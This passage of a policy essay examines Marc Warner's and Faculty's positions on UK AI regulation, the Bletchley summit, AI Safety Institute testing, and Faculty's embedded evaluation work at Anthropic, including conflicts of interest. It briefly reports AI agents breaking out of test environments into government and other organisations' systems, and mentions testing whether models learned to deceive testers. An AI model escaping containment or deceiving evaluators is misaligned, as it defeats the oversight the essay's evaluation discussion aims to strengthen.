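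The Institute for Law & AI, in *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification". Lawmakers choose a measurable proxy for what they care about, and the proxy stops tracking it. Parliament's laws can fail in the same way as the instructions given to the coffee robot.

So compute is more useful for deciding which models to scrutinize than for deciding which to ban. If the compute threshold is too low, scrutiny means some time and paperwork for a harmless developer, while a ban deprives everyone of a useful model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever models they make. That would work better than a compute threshold as training gets cheaper, but it could miss a small company with a powerful model that was cheap to train.

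A limit at the EU's level would have covered the models that Faculty was installing for OpenAI's customers, since Gibson said the EU's limit included models about as sophisticated as ChatGPT. The duties would have fallen mainly on OpenAI, which trained them. Faculty's hospital forecasting models would be far below the limit. But Warner was talking about systems as smart as people or smarter, so he probably had a higher limit in mind. A limit above every existing model would have placed no burden on Faculty at the time.

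A compute rule also applies regardless of the job a model does, so it conflicts with Warner's later description of generative AI as narrow. The sensible solution, which Warner has not proposed, would be to hold the developer responsible for the model and the bank or hospital responsible for how it uses the model.

### Do strict rules drive investment away?

Warner accepted part of this objection in 2020, when he wrote in City AM that AI firms choose where to locate partly based on the rules. In 2023 he told the BBC that Britain could gain a competitive advantage by encouraging safety. His "long-term bet" was that people need safety to get value out of AI, just as they need working engines to get value out of an aeroplane.

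The bet depends on two claims. The first is that people will not use AI they can't trust, which is plausible, especially in hospitals and banks. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and said that trust had suffered because AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The second claim is that the country with the stricter rules will benefit. This does not follow from the first, because a British hospital can buy safe AI from abroad, just as an airline can buy safe engines.

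The evidence on investment is poor on both sides. Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026) describes Europe's hope that stable rules shared by every member state will attract companies, but its interviewee was a European commissioner. City AM's *Starmer's Europe reset risks strangling UK AI sector with EU regulation* quotes the opposite view, that Britain's "more laissez-faire approach" has attracted investment. Neither claim separates the effect of rules from that of taxes, talent or energy prices.

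The Centre for European Reform (2024) argues more convincingly that, because developers of large models want them used worldwide, British rules similar to the EU's would add little further harm even if the EU's do hold back innovation. By the same reasoning, the British rules might also add little safety. Warner is therefore probably right that British rules for the largest models would not be ruinous, but he has not shown that they would be an advantage.

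### Has Warner changed his mind?

Warner's public statements became milder after the BBC interview. In his early 2024 column, he said only that general AI should "potentially" be regulated. The Conservative government went further that February, when its *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* made the case for future binding requirements on the most advanced general-purpose systems. By then, Faculty's digest of his lecture had left out the policy grid and warned against letting "hypothetical concerns" slow down safe AI. In autumn 2025, Warner wrote that "we need more boosterism".

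Most of this reflects a change of audience. The BBC had asked him about AGI, while the columns were for business readers in the City of London. The boosterism remark was about Britain's mood after a visit to San Francisco, not about AI law, and later in the same column he complained that people understood AI's benefits better than its risks. He had also expressed both views in the same month before. In June 2023, the month of the BBC interview, he told MIT alumni that governments trying to "regulate AI out of existence" would only set their countries back, in a discussion that Faculty linked to Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT.

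A real change came earlier, between October 2022, when Faculty opposed general rules for AI, and June 2023, when Warner suggested a general rule based on compute. ChatGPT came out between those dates. Warner has not withdrawn the idea of compute limits since then, but he did not repeat it at Gresham or in either of the later columns. That is odd, because by 2025 he was warning that people underestimated how fast AI was improving, and faster progress strengthens the case for limits.

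### The law in late 2026

Britain still has no dedicated AI law. In 2024 Labour promised to bind "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* urged the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to keep that promise. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the missing powers, including access to models, independent checks on safety claims and the power to stop a dangerous system. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers had tabled a clause in October that would let them inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. But ministers want an international agreement before a dedicated law, and hope to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure it (Business Quarter, 2026, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI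 regulation*). On 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

The EU already has a compute threshold, security duties for the most powerful models and, since August 2026, powers to inspect general-purpose models and restrict their sale. On advanced AI, EU law is therefore the closest to what Warner described to the BBC, though he had urged Britain not to follow the EU. Britain has kept roughly the light regime that Faculty endorsed in 2022.

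## The Bletchley summit and who should test AI models

Rules for advanced AI do little unless someone checks that developers follow them. Britain began to organise such checks around the time of the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Faculty was working on them before the summit opened. Warner argued soon afterwards that the government should set the standards for testing and leave much of the testing to others. In September 2026 Faculty took on a large share of such testing as an evaluator inside Anthropic.

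### The summit

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, held the summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked in the Second World War. Twenty-eight governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about managing AI's risks. Big technology companies also made a voluntary agreement with ten countries and the EU to cooperate on testing advanced models before and after release. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which would do Britain's share of the testing.

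Warner attended the Bletchley summit, according to the Ditchley Foundation, and his company had helped officials prepare for it. The science and technology department hired Faculty in September 2023 to help it understand the threats from AI. Faculty's red team looked at whether a lone terrorist could use existing AI systems, and whether those systems would help someone who wanted to cause mass destruction. Warner had lost his seat on the AI Council when the government disbanded it that summer, but he remained close to people in the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI.

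A few days before the summit, Warner gave a press interview that Faculty has put on its website. His main proposal was that Britain should build its own rival to ChatGPT for the security services, which he called a "crucial capability for national security and defence". Government advisers were debating whether to rely on American companies for this technology. Warner thought that in defence the country would want "as much control as possible". A foreign supplier can change or withdraw a model, and an intelligence agency may not want to send secret documents to that supplier.

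He doubted that the government was buying enough hardware. It wanted about 5,000 of the processors that do most of AI's calculations, while companies, he said, were thinking about 30,000, and then 100,000 for the next generation of models. If the chips are the same and run for the same time, 5,000 do a sixth of the work of 30,000 and a twentieth of the work of 100,000. The growth in training compute that Warner described at Gresham works out at roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leaders' compute is about 16 months behind, and one with a twentieth is about 26 months behind. That gap would have mattered, because a report that the intelligence agency GCHQ co-wrote in August 2023 had concluded that ChatGPT could replace only an "extremely junior analyst".

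Warner had asked for strong limits on compute only four months earlier. The two requests are compatible if the limits apply only to systems near or above human ability. But every other country can make the same case for its own security services, and outsiders can't easily audit a secret model. National programmes of this kind would therefore make a limit harder to agree and enforce. Warner did not discuss this problem in the interview. Faculty sells AI to the defence sector, so it might have gained from the programme he proposed.

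Warner said the risks the summit addressed were "very real" and put himself among those who "care about long-term risks". He did not want a repeat of global warming, which people had started to think about only once it was serious. He expected that people would eventually need some kind of vetting or licence to use the most powerful systems. He also defended Sunak's decision to invite China, which the former prime minister Liz Truss had asked Sunak to reverse.

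### Two verdicts on Bletchley

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and gave a favourable account in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He admitted the agreements had little detail and thought the event was more a conference than a summit. But he valued it because governments and companies had started talking early, which they had failed to do with the internet, and had arranged further meetings in South Korea and France. Like Warner, he thought global rules would mean little without China.

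Martin drew a different lesson from history, though. He wrote that governments had once worried about a "Cyber 9/11" and put effort into a threat that barely existed, while criminals exploited ordinary software flaws every day. He feared that talk of extinction could similarly divert attention from AI's practical dangers. Warner's example suggests preparing early, but Martin's shows that governments can prepare for the wrong disaster. Which one fits AI depends on how likely the disaster is, and neither man gave a probability. The events of 2026, when AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, make loss of control look less remote than it did in 2023, but they don't show that it would be catastrophic.

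Academics at King's College London were more critical in *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023). Peta Masters, a computer scientist, suspected the leading developers of exaggerating their products' abilities and dangers to keep control of future decisions. Mercedes Bunz, of the arts and humanities faculty, complained that the declaration reminded companies of their responsibility for safety but gave them no framework to follow. She found it astonishing that Britain was leaving the government's work to businesses.

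### Warner's advice to the AI Safety Institute

Warner thought businesses could do much of that work if the government told them how. In February 2024 he told the Guardian that AISI had made a "really great start" and that he didn't think he had ever seen anything in government move as fast. But he worried that it would end up "on the hook" for checking many models and "red teaming everything", and that a backlog would build up because it lacked the staff to test them all in time. He wanted it to write standards that other governments and companies could use for their own red teaming, which he called a "much more scalable, long-term vision".

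Suppose the institute can test two models a month and developers release five. The backlog grows by three a month and reaches 36 after a year, when people are already using most of the waiting models. More staff will clear the queue only if the institute grows faster than the number of releases. A written standard takes about the same work to produce whether five teams use it or fifty.

Shortly after Warner spoke, AISI acknowledged that it could not test "all released models" and said it would concentrate on the most advanced. This simpler approach reduces the number of models to test without handing the tests to anyone else. It also fits Warner's greatest fear, since a system more capable than people would presumably come from the most advanced models. It does less about a weaker model that criminals could misuse, the case John Gibson of Faculty raised at the Royal Society later that month.

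When Warner gave this advice, Faculty held contracts with AISI that included helping it test whether users could prompt models to breach their own safety guidelines. Warner therefore had an interest in the answer, though it's not obvious which answer would have paid better. An institute that tested everything might have bought more from Faculty, while one that wrote standards would have helped to create a market for Faculty to sell tests to developers and other governments.

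Red teaming is hard to standardise, which is a weakness in the proposal that the backlog argument doesn't address. AISI could specify which kinds of misuse to try, for how many hours and with what access to the model, but it could not specify the testers' skill, so one team could find a flaw that another team following the same instructions missed. If the developer chooses and pays the team, it has a reason to prefer the one that finds less.

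The institute also has to test some models itself to learn what a good standard would contain. Some tests, such as those on weapons, may need secret knowledge that a government would not share widely. This is consistent with Warner's position, since he objected only to AISI "trying to do everything itself".

AISI has done some of both. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free software framework that anyone can use to test a model, and late that year it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute also supports outside testers, including METR, which lists it among its funders. Faculty was still working with the institute on baseline safety assessments of general-purpose models when Accenture agreed to buy the company, according to AI Spectrum India's *Accenture to acquire Faculty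 to scale AI capabilities*. Inspect is probably the closest thing to what Warner wanted, but it does not specify which tests a model must pass.

### Faculty inside Anthropic

By September 2026 the leading developers were offering outsiders much closer access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both said they would welcome evaluators with the same access as an employee, during a week of public alarm about AI safety. The News International described that week in *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). On 18 September Anthropic named Accenture as its first such evaluator, with Faculty leading the work.

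Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as evaluating and red teaming models, assessing their alignment, and testing the safeguards against misuse. An embedded evaluator can also observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. If a finished model refused to explain how to make a pathogen, an outside tester would record the refusal. An evaluator inside the company might also learn that an earlier version had answered, and that the engineers had fixed the problem only for questions in English.

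Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Neither kind of funding exists yet. Accenture's shares rose 7 per cent in extended trading, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), so investors evidently expected the evaluation business to be valuable.

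Anthropic said it chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses and governments use AI. That knowledge helps predict what will go wrong in a bank or a hospital, but it is less useful for finding out whether a model in training has learned to deceive its testers. For that, Accenture depends on Faculty, which had already done safety work for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic also wrote that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings. That is true of public standards, but there was a private one, AEF-1, and METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were among its early adopters.

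### Can a business partner be an independent evaluator?

In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on its Claude models and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, its programming tool. Amodei called this "our largest ever deployment". The two companies also set up a joint business group to sell Claude-based services to large organisations. Accenture agreed to buy Faculty the following month, so Faculty gained this connection to Anthropic through its new owner.

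On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI developers should not own or govern their evaluators, and that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with them or accept payment that depends on what they find. They also wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unfavourable report. The letter does not mention Accenture, but Accenture clearly has other significant business with Claude's developer, since it trains 30,000 people to use Claude and sells services built on it.

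The danger exists even if everyone is honest. If Faculty's team finds a serious flaw in a new Claude model a week before its release, a public report could delay a product that colleagues at Accenture have promised to clients. Even without orders to keep quiet, the team might give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt on a close question, and alignment assessments contain many of them. David Duvenaud, who once led an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, signed the letter. He told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*, that developers should not be "grading their own homework" and that evaluators must be free of any question of a conflict of interest.

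Financial auditing has faced a similar problem. Companies pay their own auditors, and few people object to that in itself. But the accounting firm Arthur Andersen also sold consulting services to the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and after Enron collapsed, American law barred auditors from selling many such services to the listed companies they audit. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting arm but broke away before the collapse.) Auditors also work to standards that their clients did not write, a protection that embedded evaluators don't yet have.

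Anthropic's own, softer test, published in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that an evaluator should not hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive the loss of Anthropic's money, but Faculty might find it harder. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, or half a million dollars for each of the 400 or so people Faculty had when it was sold. Some of Anthropic's investment may not go to Accenture, and much of whatever does would pay for new staff and computing. Even so, Faculty, which writes the assessments, could come to rely on Anthropic far more than Accenture does. And as more of Accenture's developers work in Claude Code, it becomes harder to say that Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic operationally.

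Faculty's government work could also create a conflict of interest. If AISI still uses Faculty to help assess general-purpose models, the company could be advising the state about a model while the model's developer pays it for an opinion. Separate teams and a rule against working on both sides would reduce the problem. The defence contracts matter less here, though selling AI to the military gives Faculty some reason to avoid conclusions that would keep the best models out of its own projects.

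The letter's sponsors have interests too. The forum is a coalition of evaluation organisations that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. A rule against other business would keep large consultancies out of its members' field. These interests are a reason to judge the argument on its merits, and the auditing precedent supports it. Many of the signatories, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, are academics.

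### The other evaluators

The best reply to the objection is that Faculty is not Anthropic's only evaluator. On 15 October Anthropic said that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. It said it was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people, with workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. If several evaluators study the same question and publish their answers, it should be easier to notice when one of them is too lenient.

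METR's experience also shows that clean funding doesn't guarantee an open report. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. The signatories of September's letter had accepted redactions for intellectual property if they were time-limited. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and whether the findings depended on it. Faculty should have the same right, because readers who don't know that evidence is missing can't allow for it.

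Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic prefers, would address only part of the objection. Developers could pay into a common fund whose managers chose the evaluators, so that no developer could punish a harsh report by ending a contract. But Accenture would still have a conflict of interest because it sells Claude. To remove that conflict, Accenture would have to stop evaluating Anthropic, give up much of its business with it, or make Faculty so independent that its staff had no reason to care about Accenture's sales.

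### Private testing without public standards

In 2024 Warner wanted a public institute to write the standards and other organisations to test models against them. The Anthropic agreement provides private testing on a scale he could hardly have expected then, but the public standards are missing. Faculty and Anthropic are working out the method as they go, and it may become the custom for everyone else. New fields often start this way, and Faculty's experience would be useful to whoever writes the rules. But if no one else writes them, others will judge Faculty and Anthropic's work by a standard the two companies set themselves.

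Embedded evaluation is also harder to standardise than the red teaming Warner had in mind, because another team can repeat a test on a finished model but not six months of conversations with engineers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. It is probably sensible to standardise the terms of the work and let evaluators choose their methods. AISI could specify what an evaluator must be able to see, how long a developer may withhold a finding, and what other business the two may do together. It could take much of the text from the AEF-1 standard and the September letter.

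The rule about other business would be an addition to Warner's plan. He spoke to the Guardian about how to test models and how to test enough of them, but not about who should be allowed to test them. Faculty was then an independent company with a government contract, and the question was less pressing for it than it is now.
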